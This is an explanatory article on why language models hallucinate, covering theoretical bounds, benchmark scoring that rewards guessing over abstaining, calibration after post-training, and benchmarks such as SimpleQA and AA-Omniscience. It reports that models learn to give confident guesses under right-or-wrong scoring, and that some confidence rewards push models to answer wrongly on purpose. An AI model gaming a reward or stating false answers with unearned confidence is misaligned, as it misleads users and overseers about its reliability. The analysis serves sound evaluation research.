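This argument first appeared in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which considers models that write without a prompt. Its example is a post about what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, where and why. Predictive text on a phone works better when it treats many such sentences as likely. But a model that generates sentences from the same probabilities will mostly describe lunches that nobody ate.

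Their simplest bound is:

g(H) ≥ MF − Mis(g, p) − 3e^(−s)/γ − √(6 ln(6/γ)/n)

Here g(H) is the probability that the model generates a hallucination, MF is the share of facts that appear exactly once among n training documents, and Mis(g, p) measures miscalibration. The number s describes how rare facts are, with at most e^(−s) facts per falsehood. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − γ for any chosen γ (δ in the paper). If half of all lunch posts appear only once, a calibrated model would hallucinate in about half of the lunch posts it writes.

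More training text doesn't necessarily reduce the fraction of facts that appear only once. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many collections, such as those in which item frequencies follow a power law, a constant fraction of items appears exactly once however large the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicates from training data, which could leave some repeated facts with only one appearance.

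The theorem implies something different for academic references. Authors and institutions want people to find their papers, so even an uncited paper tends to appear on a CV, an institutional page and several indexes. If almost every reference appears more than once, the missing share is close to zero, and Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical need for a model to invent references. They suggest other causes, such as limited capacity, since a model's parameters must store much more than article titles.

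If they are right, better models or a database lookup could remove invented references without contradicting the theorem. In the authorship study, GPT-4o could often recognise authors it couldn't name, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it. Citation counts don't show how many copies of a reference remained after duplicates were removed, so some of those papers may have appeared in the training data only once or not at all.

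The 2025 inequality also covers errors caused by a weak model. Let opt be the lowest misclassification rate that any model in a given family can achieve, at any threshold, when classifying statements. Then every model in the family has an error rate of at least 2 · opt, minus the same correction terms.

Kalai and colleagues use trigram models to illustrate errors that come from a model's own limits. These models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the two before it. A trigram model should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man with "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model can't tell them apart, and if they are equally common, it must get at least half of the completions wrong. Modern models have no trouble with this sentence. Similarly, DeepSeek-R1 correctly counted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, which DeepSeek-V3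 failed to do. A better model can remove errors like these, but it can't by itself supply a birthday that was never in the data.

### Who can escape the bound?

Some of the assumptions make the result stronger. The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors and that users' questions resemble that text. In practice, training text contains falsehoods and users ask unusual questions, so real error rates are probably higher.

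The result also assumes that a model cannot infer unseen facts from its training data, but many real facts can be inferred. Kalai and Vempala note that a model might hallucinate less about people who eat predictably, since it could learn their habits. They also see no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, because arithmetic follows rules. The bound therefore applies only to particular kinds of fact and does not give an overall hallucination rate for a chatbot.

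The most important condition is calibration. Kalai and colleagues state that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They describe a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers questions in the database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and calculations such as 3 + 8, and it outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is poorly calibrated (its δ is large).

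Suppose the training text would have contained a date for the unseen birthday, but the model always replies "I don't know". The model then puts all its probability on a reply that never appears in the text. This makes δ equal to 1 and the bound negative, so the theorem no longer implies any errors. A model that always gives the same wrong date also has a δ of 1, but it is wrong every time. A model must be miscalibrated to avoid the errors the bound implies, but miscalibration only helps if the probability moves to abstentions or correct answers.

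Pretraining does little to teach a model to abstain. A calibrated model abstains about as often as the writers of its training text do, and people seldom publish a sentence that starts to state a fact and then admits that the writer doesn't know it. Models therefore have to learn to abstain mostly in post-training, which doesn't have to match the frequencies in the text.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could avoid hallucination just by giving up calibration. They keep the 2023 framework and define a model's innovation as the probability it gives to statements outside its training data. If the training data are all true, a model that hallucinates must be innovating. They prove that a model that innovates will also, with high probability, hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated.

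The framework assumes that true statements are rare and that, after training, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If one unseen statement in a million is true, then on average only a millionth of the probability a model gives to unseen statements falls on true ones and the rest falls on hallucinations, however the model distributes it.

Under the weaker set of assumptions in the 2023 paper, the guaranteed amount of hallucination shrinks as the corpus grows, so enough data might have solved the problem. Das and Srivastava remove this dependence on corpus size. More data can still make innovation less necessary, but it doesn't reduce the guaranteed amount of hallucination for a given amount of innovation.

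The result is narrower than it may sound. In this framework, a fact is any statement that the source of the training data could produce. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true sentence that Wikipedia doesn't contain would count as a hallucination. The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true also rules out inference, although much of what people want from these models is conclusions that nobody has written down. The assumption is reasonable for arbitrary facts, where a model should repeat what it has seen or abstain.

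### Errors that no program can avoid

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, prove a theorem about all computer programs that turn an input string into an output string. They assume that each input has exactly one correct output. By their definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gives a wrong output for at least one input. This is much broader than confident fabrication, because it also counts a wrong sum or a wrong answer hedged with doubt.

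Their proof uses diagonalisation, the method Georg Cantor used to show that there are more real numbers than natural numbers. They number all the models in some list, treating each stage of training as a separate model, and number all the questions. They then construct a ground truth that disagrees with model 0 on question 0, model 1 on question 1, and so on. The table shows the start of such a construction, with bold marking the answers that the ground truth contradicts.

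| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 1 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Constructed ground truth | no | yes | no |

Every model on the list is now wrong about at least one question. A slightly stronger construction, which needs questions with more than two possible answers, makes the true answer to question n differ from the answers of models 1 through n. Model 5 is then wrong about question 5 and all of the infinitely many questions after it. Since a list can contain just one model, the result applies to every computable model.

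The weakness is that the proof starts with the models and then constructs a ground truth to defeat them. Every model therefore fails in some possible world, but there is no reason to think that the truth about birthdays or court cases has the structure of such a world. Xu and colleagues argue that their formal world is part of the real one, so the result applies there too. This argument is less convincing than the proof. It shows that no model can be right about everything computable, which is a much higher standard than users need.

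One of the concrete tasks Xu and colleagues name is listing every 50-character string over a two-letter alphabet. There are more than 10¹⁵ of these strings, so no existing model could write them all out in a reasonable time, but a model can decline to start the list. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also say that their theorem for all computable models doesn't apply to systems that receive outside knowledge, for example from a search engine or a database. The theorem does imply that prompting a model to check its own reasoning can't remove every error.

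Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it by constructing one ground truth on which every possible model fails infinitely often. They object to the practical conclusion because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability. Suppose someone picks a positive whole number at random, choosing 1 with probability ½, 2 with probability ¼, and so on. Infinitely many numbers are larger than 20, but the chance of picking one of them is less than one in a million.

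One result proves that, for any ground truth and any distribution of questions, a suitable training method can make the probability of hallucination as small as desired, provided there is enough correct training data and users' questions come from the same distribution as those in the training data. The proof uses a program called Rote Memorizer, which stores question-and-answer pairs and returns an empty string for any other question.

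However, the amount of data required grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters, and the guarantee requires more training examples than that to cover questions of that length. Suzuki and colleagues also show that no method can do much better in the worst case without assumptions about how language works. They don't propose the memoriser as a practical system. They conclude that if hallucination is a problem in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the limit shown by the diagonal argument.

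That is a fair reply to Xu and colleagues, but it doesn't address the singleton bound. Kalai and Vempala's theorem assumes that training documents are drawn from the same distribution that defines the facts, yet Suzuki and colleagues mistakenly set it aside as a case where the training data and the real world have different distributions. The results are instead compatible because the memoriser succeeds only when there is so much data that almost no question is new. At that point the share of unseen facts is close to zero, so the minimum error rate set by the singleton bound is close to zero too.

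### Valid output and full coverage

A model that only ever produced the sentence "I am a language model" would never hallucinate, but it would be useless. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) studies how much a model has to give up to avoid invalid output. Here "language" has its mathematical meaning, a set of valid strings. The model is given examples from one language and is told only that this language is on a possibly infinite list of candidates.

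The results concern two goals for a learner as the number of training examples grows. A learner is consistent if the probability that it can produce an invalid string or repeat a training example goes to zero. It has breadth if the probability that it can produce every valid string it hasn't seen goes to one. Failure to achieve breadth is called mode collapse.

A toy example shows why consistency and breadth conflict. Suppose that either all positive whole numbers are valid or all but one are, and the learner isn't told which. Its examples include thousands of numbers but not 17. If 17 is valid, the learner must include it to achieve breadth, but if 17 is the forbidden number, the learner must leave it out to stay consistent. Valid examples alone can never prove that 17 is forbidden, because it could always be the next example.

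The learner can still eventually avoid invalid outputs by always adding 1 to the largest number it has seen. All its outputs are valid once the examples have passed the forbidden number, but it offers only one number at a time. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed in 2024 that some consistent strategy exists for every countable list of languages (one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on). They asked whether a consistent strategy could also have breadth.

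Kalavasis and colleagues prove that, for most lists of candidate languages, a generator that produces text one token at a time can't avoid hallucinating and still have breadth, the ability to produce every valid string. This applies even to a language model that uses a code interpreter. The result holds for every list on which no learner could eventually identify the true language from valid examples alone, and Gold and Angluin showed that most interesting lists are of this kind. Two weaker versions of breadth are no easier to achieve, at least for generators whose output eventually stops changing.

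Breadth is a very demanding goal, though. A medical chatbot doesn't need to be able to produce every true sentence about medicine, and it has good reason to give up some breadth by abstaining on obscure questions. The theorem rules out a perfect combination of breadth and accuracy, but it doesn't establish how much breadth a model must lose to achieve a given error rate, so it leaves room for useful compromises.

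It also depends on the learner seeing only valid examples. If it also sees examples of invalid strings, it can achieve both consistency and breadth for every countable list. In the toy example, someone only has to tell the learner that 17 is forbidden. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that post-training feedback on what a model should not say may be crucial for reducing hallucination without making the model's output too narrow. The result assumes unlimited examples, so it doesn't show that the amount of feedback developers can collect in practice is enough.

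*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) replaces the earlier all-or-nothing standard with a limit on how often a generator makes errors, even if it goes on making them forever. It proves a strict hierarchy in which allowing a higher error rate makes more collections of languages possible to generate. Countable collections are at the easy end, since a generator can handle them with only finitely many errors. At the other end is a collection for which no generator can keep its hallucination rate below any fixed level under 100%. The hardest cases are mathematical constructions, and the paper's results do not establish where the questions people ask a chatbot belong in the hierarchy.

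### Some error, frequent error and confident error

People who call hallucination inevitable may mean that language models will always make some errors, that they will always have a high error rate, or that they will always state some errors confidently. The proofs support these claims to very different degrees.

The diagonal argument proves that a system that has to answer every possible question without outside help will make some errors, and hard computational problems are real examples. But the claim is weak, since it would hold for a model that made one mistake in a billion answers. It also doesn't apply to a system that answers a fixed set of questions and declines the rest.

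A high rate is unavoidable only when the questions concern arbitrary facts, the training data lacks many of the answers, and the model replies as its training text would. The rate then depends on the kind of fact, and could be high for birthdays in obituaries and close to zero for well-indexed publications. The 20% in the birthday example is an illustrative assumption, and a real forecast would need the singleton rate of an actual corpus. A search tool also changes the conditions, because an answer missing from the training data may still be on the web.

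None of these theorems shows that confident error is unavoidable. Suppose that 20% of birthday questions are about people who never appear in the training data. A model with a perfect memory could say "I don't know" to those questions and answer the rest correctly, so its error rate would be zero. If the training text always gives a date, the model's δ would be 0.20, which exactly cancels the singleton rate in the bound.

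Such a model would need to recognise which facts it has seen, and real models do this imperfectly, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's response to familiar names showed. This is an engineering problem, and the theorems here don't establish how far developers can reduce it. Developers may also have little incentive to try, because a test that counts only correct answers would rank a model higher if it guessed. Guesses at the unseen 20% would be right once in 365 attempts, which would raise the model's accuracy from 80% to 80.05% but make almost 20% of its answers confident errors.

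## Why does fabrication survive post-training?

Developers have so far only partly succeeded in using post-training to teach models to say "I don't know" about facts they have never seen. Kalai and colleagues (2025) blame the tests that developers use to compare models, because most of these tests give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer.

### Right-or-wrong marking

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and an abstention. A model with a probability p of being right earns, on average, this many points by guessing:

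p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0 = p

Abstaining earns 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero and is never worse.

The paper's proof covers a test-taker who has no idea which answer the marker will accept. If the list of possible answers is finite and the marker accepts at least one that isn't an abstention, some such answer must have a positive probability of being right. Giving that answer beats abstaining, whatever else the test-taker believes.

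This argument holds however the model works. A model that can search the web faces the same choice whenever the search finds nothing useful. A more accurate model would still have this problem, because some facts, such as unlisted birthdays, will remain unavailable.

Kalai and colleagues also use the argument to explain why adding hallucination tests has not solved the problem. If a model starts too many answers with "Certainly", a single test that penalises the word can correct this, because dropping the word doesn't lower the model's scores on other tests. Abstaining, however, lowers its score on nearly every other test.

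### How ten benchmarks treat "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four leaderboards in June 2025 to find out how common right-or-wrong marking is. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard combine existing tests, and three tests appear on both. The other two each rank models on a single benchmark. SWE-bench consists of software bugs to fix, and Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions.

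Nine of the ten benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth, WildBench, gave only a little. WildBench uses a language model to grade replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Under its grading instructions, a fair answer with some problems, such as hallucinations, gets 5 or 6, and an answer that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4. "I don't know" would probably get 3 or 4, so a partly invented answer could score higher than an abstention.

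The review is small and covers tests chosen for their influence, not at random. One of the nine, IFEval, checks whether a model follows instructions such as avoiding commas, so a model that declined would simply have failed the task. The full HELM collection also includes a test of social bias on which "I don't know" is often the right answer. But developers report these benchmarks when they release models. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, included GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, all among the nine.

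Humanity's Last Exam also publishes a calibration error, which was above 70% for most models at the time. Calibration error doesn't measure hallucination, because a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero.

### Two models on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues published their SimpleQA comparison of o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini on OpenAI's website in September 2025. The 2026 version of their paper repeats the comparison and adds a condition in which the prompt tells both models that only correct answers earn credit, so they should make their best guess.

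| Test | Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| Repeat, 2026 paper | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Repeat, 2026 paper | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Repeat, told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| Repeat, told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

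A very small penalty for wrong answers would overturn o4-mini's two-point lead in the 2025 comparison. Deducting L points per wrong answer gives o4-mini 24 − 75L points per hundred questions and the newer model 22 − 26L. The two are level at L = 2/49, or about 0.04 of a point, and any larger penalty puts the newer model ahead.

The last row shows how much GPT-5-mini's low error rate depends on abstaining. When told to guess, it is slightly more accurate than o4-mini and makes almost as many errors. It answers about 62 more questions in every hundred, which adds about 6 correct answers and 56 wrong ones. If the extra answers were all to questions it had previously declined, it got only about 9% of them right, compared with 43% of those it chose to answer. The model was therefore fairly good at picking which questions to decline.

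These results also show that right-or-wrong marking doesn't force developers to release models that guess, though it may give them an incentive to. OpenAI released a model with lower SimpleQA accuracy than its predecessor, even though most leaderboards ranked models by accuracy at the time.

### A stated confidence target

Kalai and colleagues propose adding an instruction to each question that tells the model to answer only if its confidence is above a target t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For a model with a probability p of being right, the average score for answering is:

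p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile if the expected score is above 0, the score for abstaining. Multiplying this inequality by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The term pt cancels from both sides, leaving p > t, so the break-even point is the stated target.

With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives 2 in one place, which would move the break-even point to two-thirds, but its formula and the 2026 version both give 3.)

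- A model that is 60% sure would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain.
- A model that is 90% sure would average 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so it should answer.
- A model that is exactly 75% sure would average 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, so the choice makes no difference.

A tester can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving t points for abstaining and 0 for an error. At t = 0.75, the model that is 60% sure would average 0.6 points by answering, but is guaranteed 0.75 by abstaining.

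Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, used in India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine and formerly in the American SAT. The proposal adds two things to it. The prompt states the penalty, and the rule applies to the main benchmarks as well as to specialised hallucination tests. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers would never agree on one hidden penalty, because the harm done by an error depends on how the model is used. If the penalty is stated, a single model can do well at every setting by guessing when there is no penalty and abstaining when the penalty is high. They call this behavioural calibration.

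In the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues tested whether such scoring would change which techniques look worth adopting. Four models answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Then, as a simple safeguard, each model answered twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The table gives average scores per question, with and without the safeguard.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Stated penalty of 1 | Stated penalty of 1, with safeguard |
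|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced the accuracy of all four models because some of the answers it removed were correct. It improved all four models' scores when the scoring included a stated penalty for wrong answers. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject a technique that makes the models more reliable.

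The experiment shows that the incentive exists, but not that it affects developers. Showing that accuracy scores cause hallucination would require a harder test, such as comparing two development programmes that differ only in the score they use to choose models. Three of the four researchers work or worked for OpenAI, whose newer model looks better under the proposed scoring. This doesn't affect the arithmetic, but it is a reason to want independent tests.

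### From the scoreboard into training

A benchmark can influence a model without being part of its training, because developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by benchmark scores. Reinforcement learning can build the same incentive directly into the model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer, for example against a maths problem's known solution, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes this method as the dominant way to train reasoning models.

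Reinforcement learning usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention. If a model abstains in ten attempts at a hard question and guesses in ten others, and one guess happens to be right, training reinforces that guess and none of the abstentions. IBM engineer Chris Hay, quoted in the company's online magazine IBM Think, describes reinforcement learning as "You got this right, have a cookie".

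A correctness-only reward also gives a model no reason to report its confidence honestly. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) considers models that state a confidence with each answer. Under this reward, claiming to be 20% sure earns the same as claiming to be 99% sure, whether the answer is right or wrong. The paper places this reward at the overconfident end of the range of schemes it studies.

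Human preference ratings can have a similar effect. A rater choosing between a specific date and "I don't know" may well prefer the date if they can't check it. Training on many such judgments would make specific answers more likely even when the model has little basis for them. However, Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which training on human feedback reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. This kind of training may work much better on falsehoods that raters can often recognise, such as popular myths, than on those few would notice, such as an invented dissertation title.

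### What happens to calibration

GPT-4's loss of calibration after reinforcement learning is the best-known evidence that post-training makes models overconfident, but researchers have since found the same pattern in other models. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measured calibration over the meaning of answers, counting different wordings of the same answer together. Nearly all the base models it tested, even those with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated when they answered directly, but post-training could break this calibration. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to the wording of a question than the base model.

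Post-training is not the only possible cause. The base models in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* also became miscalibrated on maths problems when they reasoned step by step before answering, even without training to please a rater or pass a test. The chat format may matter too, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) investigates this possibility. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) cites an experiment in which post-trained models were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. Right-or-wrong marking doesn't obviously explain either result.

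Worse calibration can be a good sign, depending on what "calibration" means. In a talk on his work with Kalai and colleagues, coauthor Santosh Vempala said that post-training reduces both hallucination and calibration, and that reducing hallucination is what it should do. He meant calibration as the pretraining bound defines it, which a model loses by abstaining more often than abstentions appear in its training text. Such a model's stated confidence can still match how often it is right. The GPT-4 result is less reassuring because it comes from multiple-choice questions where the only options were A to D, so the model can't have lost calibration by moving probability to "I don't know".

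### Would better scoring be enough?

If fabrication starts in pretraining, developers could try to fix it there, for example by penalising "I don't know" less than a wrong prediction. Vempala told IBM Think that this "might have other undesirable consequences". Researchers don't fully understand why predicting the next token works so well for producing whole documents, so they can't tell whether a different objective would make the model worse overall. That uncertainty doesn't show the change would fail, but it explains why the proposal concerns evaluation and post-training.

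Users may also want confident answers. Kate Soule, who manages IBM's Granite models, points out that a model which says "I don't know" to everything isn't very useful. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer half of the questions. A chatbot that did the same with its users' questions might lose them to one that guessed. Developers would then have a commercial reason to keep the guesses even if every benchmark penalised them.

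The evidence on users is less clear than this objection suggests. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite studies in which people tended to act on wrong answers that sounded confident and to double-check correct answers that sounded hesitant. People can trust confident answers more without preferring them, and the second finding suggests that expressing doubt prompts users to check. A stated target could meet both needs, with a low t for a pub quiz and a high t for a drug dose. But users rarely state a target, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so the model would still have to infer the stakes.

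A harder problem is that the rule for when to answer assumes that the model's confidence is accurate, as Tan and colleagues note, and no scoring rule can ensure that it is. Suppose a model is 90% confident in its answers but right only 60% of the time. At t = 0.75 it will answer, because its confidence implies an average gain of 0.6 points per question, but it will lose an average of 0.6.

Current models make this mistake. In the SimpleQA experiment, all four models scored below zero when the stated penalty was 3 or 9, so each would have done better by declining every question. *I-CALM* (2026), which tested stated rewards and penalties on two OpenAI models, found that GPT-4o mini reported confidence of 0.9 to 1.0 in most of its answers, including many wrong ones. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026) reports that one model claimed almost 100% confidence on all twelve factual questions in a task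 and got eight right, although twelve questions are too few to conclude much.

These models still have some information about their limits. GPT-5 mini mostly declined questions it would have got wrong, and the safeguard improved scores just by comparing a model's own answers. *I-CALM* also found that its prompts helped both models separate doubtful answers from better ones, even though GPT-5 mini used much more of the confidence scale than GPT-4o mini. Scoring can therefore encourage a model to act on the uncertainty it can detect. Making that detection more accurate is a separate task, and a high penalty shows how much it still needs to improve.

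Developers can use the same rule as a training reward, but they must design it carefully. Tan and colleagues show that some rewards for stated confidence encourage a model to answer wrongly on purpose. One such reward subtracts the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). A deliberately wrong answer given with almost no confidence loses almost nothing, while an honest answer from a model that is 60% sure loses 0.24 on average. Adding a point for each correct answer removes the incentive, because the honest answer then scores 0.36 on average.

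### Have developers changed their scoring?

By 2026, at least one developer had reported a score that penalises errors. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. Kalai and colleagues consider this kind of scoring better than accuracy but not suitable for every use, and suggest stating the scoring rule in the prompt. The AA-Omniscience index, a separate test of factual knowledge, also deducts points for errors.

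Calibration reporting has lagged behind. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them, although OpenAI had published such results for GPT-4 in 2023. The two researchers describe their review as an illustration that may have missed isolated cases. A developer could also penalise errors without reporting calibration. In September 2026 the researchers were still asking major leaderboards to add a calibration column.

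Researchers have adopted the idea faster. Tan and colleagues build on two other papers from 2026 that average the penalty t/(1 − t) over many values of t to create a training reward. A laboratory can train a model this way without waiting for leaderboards to change, but the model may still look worse than its rivals where accuracy is the main metric.

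## How is confident fabrication measured?

Every test of hallucination needs a way to decide whether a statement is false or unsupported. Many tests compare the model's answer with an answer key. Others check it against a document or the web, or ask about things that don't exist, so that any specific answer must be an invention. The tests also divide the number of errors by different totals, so one model can have a hallucination rate of 3% by one measure and 80% by another.

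### Short questions with known answers

SimpleQA gives a model 4,326 short questions and no source to consult. A typical question asks for the birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim. OpenAI chose short questions because a long answer can contain dozens of claims that are hard to check, as *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) explains. According to *HalluLens* (2025), a later benchmark, each question should have a single answer that is supported by evidence and doesn't change over time.

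A language model then grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score combines the share of all questions that the model got right with the share of its attempts that were right. It is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays closer to the lower value. With C correct answers, T attempts and N questions, it works out as:

F = 2C / (N + T)

A wrong answer scores slightly worse than an abstention because it increases T. One more attempt raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is above C/(N + T), which is half the current score. A model that scores 56% can therefore raise its expected score by guessing whenever its answer has more than a 28% chance of being right.

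*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), Google's corrected version of SimpleQA, reports that the original had some incorrect reference answers, near-duplicate questions and an uneven choice of subjects. For instance, 119 questions asked for the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, and about a third of all questions had a date as the answer. A model that was particularly weak on dates therefore looked worse overall than it should have.

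Haas and colleagues removed duplicates, questions that relied on websites with restrictions on AI crawlers, and surplus questions on overrepresented topics, which left 1,218 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.0% on these. They then corrected or dropped questions with conflicting sources and allowed a range for numerical answers. For example, any longitude from 33.7586 to 33.8022 now counts as correct for Lilongwe. The same model scored 58.4% on the remaining 1,073 questions, so changes to the test alone raised its score by 4.4 points.

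Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, this barely affects the score of a model that gets 40% of the questions wrong. For a model with a measured error rate of 5%, more than half of the apparent errors could be correct answers marked wrong.

As models improve, tests also become too easy to distinguish between them, which researchers call saturation. This had already happened to older tests such as TriviaQA. To avoid it in SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues dropped questions that all the leading models answered correctly, which left 1,000 questions and lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score to 55.6%. At earlier steps, they had also preferred questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong. Error rates on SimpleQA Verified therefore reflect deliberately hard questions, and those three models are at a disadvantage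 against models that weren't used to select the questions.

It can also be unclear whether a model has attempted an answer. One question asks how many years the character Burt worked in his department in the television series *Severance*. The answer key gives seven, but one model replied that the series never gives an exact number. A grader could take this as an abstention or as a false claim about the series. Haas and colleagues looked for such cases by having the automatic grader grade each response ten times and reviewing those whose grades varied most.

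SimpleQA has no separate grade for a wrong answer that the model marks as doubtful, so its error rate only approximates the rate of confident fabrication. OpenAI's researchers also left open whether a model that improves on short answers will improve on long ones.

### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that penalises wrong answers more heavily. The test comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated system writes the questions from authoritative sources and revises or discards ambiguous ones. For example, it narrowed a question about which case addressed "remoteness of damage in contract law" to a Privy Council case from 2020.

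The model has no search tool or documents. It is prompted to answer only if it is confident and told that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. Gemini 2.5 Flash then grades the response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, if the right answer is 24.8, a reply of 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect.

With c correct answers, p partially correct ones, i incorrect ones and a abstentions, the two main measures are:

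Omniscience Index = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many right answers as wrong ones scores 0. Abstentions and partial answers add nothing to the numerator. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly.

Two invented models show how much depends on the choice of measure. Each receives 100 questions and gives no partial answers.

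| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 55 | 45 |
| Wrong | 40 | 15 |
| Abstained | 5 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 45% |
| SimpleQA's F-score | 56.4% | 56.3% |
| Omniscience Index | 15 | 30 |
| Wrong answers among attempts | 42.1% | 25.0% |
| Hallucination rate | 88.9% | 27.3% |

Model A scores ten points higher on accuracy, but Model B scores fifteen points higher on the index. They are almost level on SimpleQA's score, where Model A's ten extra correct answers roughly offset its 25 extra wrong ones. Someone who can easily check the answers might still prefer Model A.

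In November 2025, real models also ranked differently by accuracy and by the index. Grok 4 and GPT-5 (at its "high" reasoning setting) had the highest accuracy, 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index score, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth, a weakness of the index that Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. Every model tested attempted at least 42% of the questions.

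The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, not among all questions. GPT-5 answered 39% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81% on the other 61%, so it was wrong on about 49% of all questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a low rate of 26%, but it still gave more wrong answers (about 22% of all questions) than correct ones (16%).

The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose Model B learns the answers to ten questions that it used to decline. It still gives 15 wrong answers, but the number of questions it fails to get right falls from 55 to 45, so its hallucination rate rises from 27% to 33%. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it lacks the right one, so a developer who wants to know how many false answers users will see needs a different figure.

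Artificial Analysis has had to deal with both saturation and possible leaks. If test questions get into a model's training data, the model may memorise the answers. According to its launch post, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the company made 600 of the questions public and kept the rest private. In October 2026 it compared 86 models on the two sets. Scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions, so there is no sign that models had memorised them. This comparison would miss a leak that affected both sets equally.

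The comparison comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which drops saturated questions and renames the index "Net Score". Most models score lower on it than on the old version, although the models have not changed. Removing questions that a model answered correctly lowers its accuracy but does not change its hallucination rate, which excludes correct answers.

Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on the new version, 4%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest Net Score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. Carbon must therefore have answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly. Argon isn't among the top three by Net Score, so it can't have answered much more than 48% correctly. Compared with Carbon, it had less knowledge, abstained more, or both.

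### Long answers, claim by claim

When someone asks for a biography, a single grade of right or wrong says little. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits a biography into short factual claims and checks each one against Wikipedia. The score for a response is:

precision = supported claims / all claims

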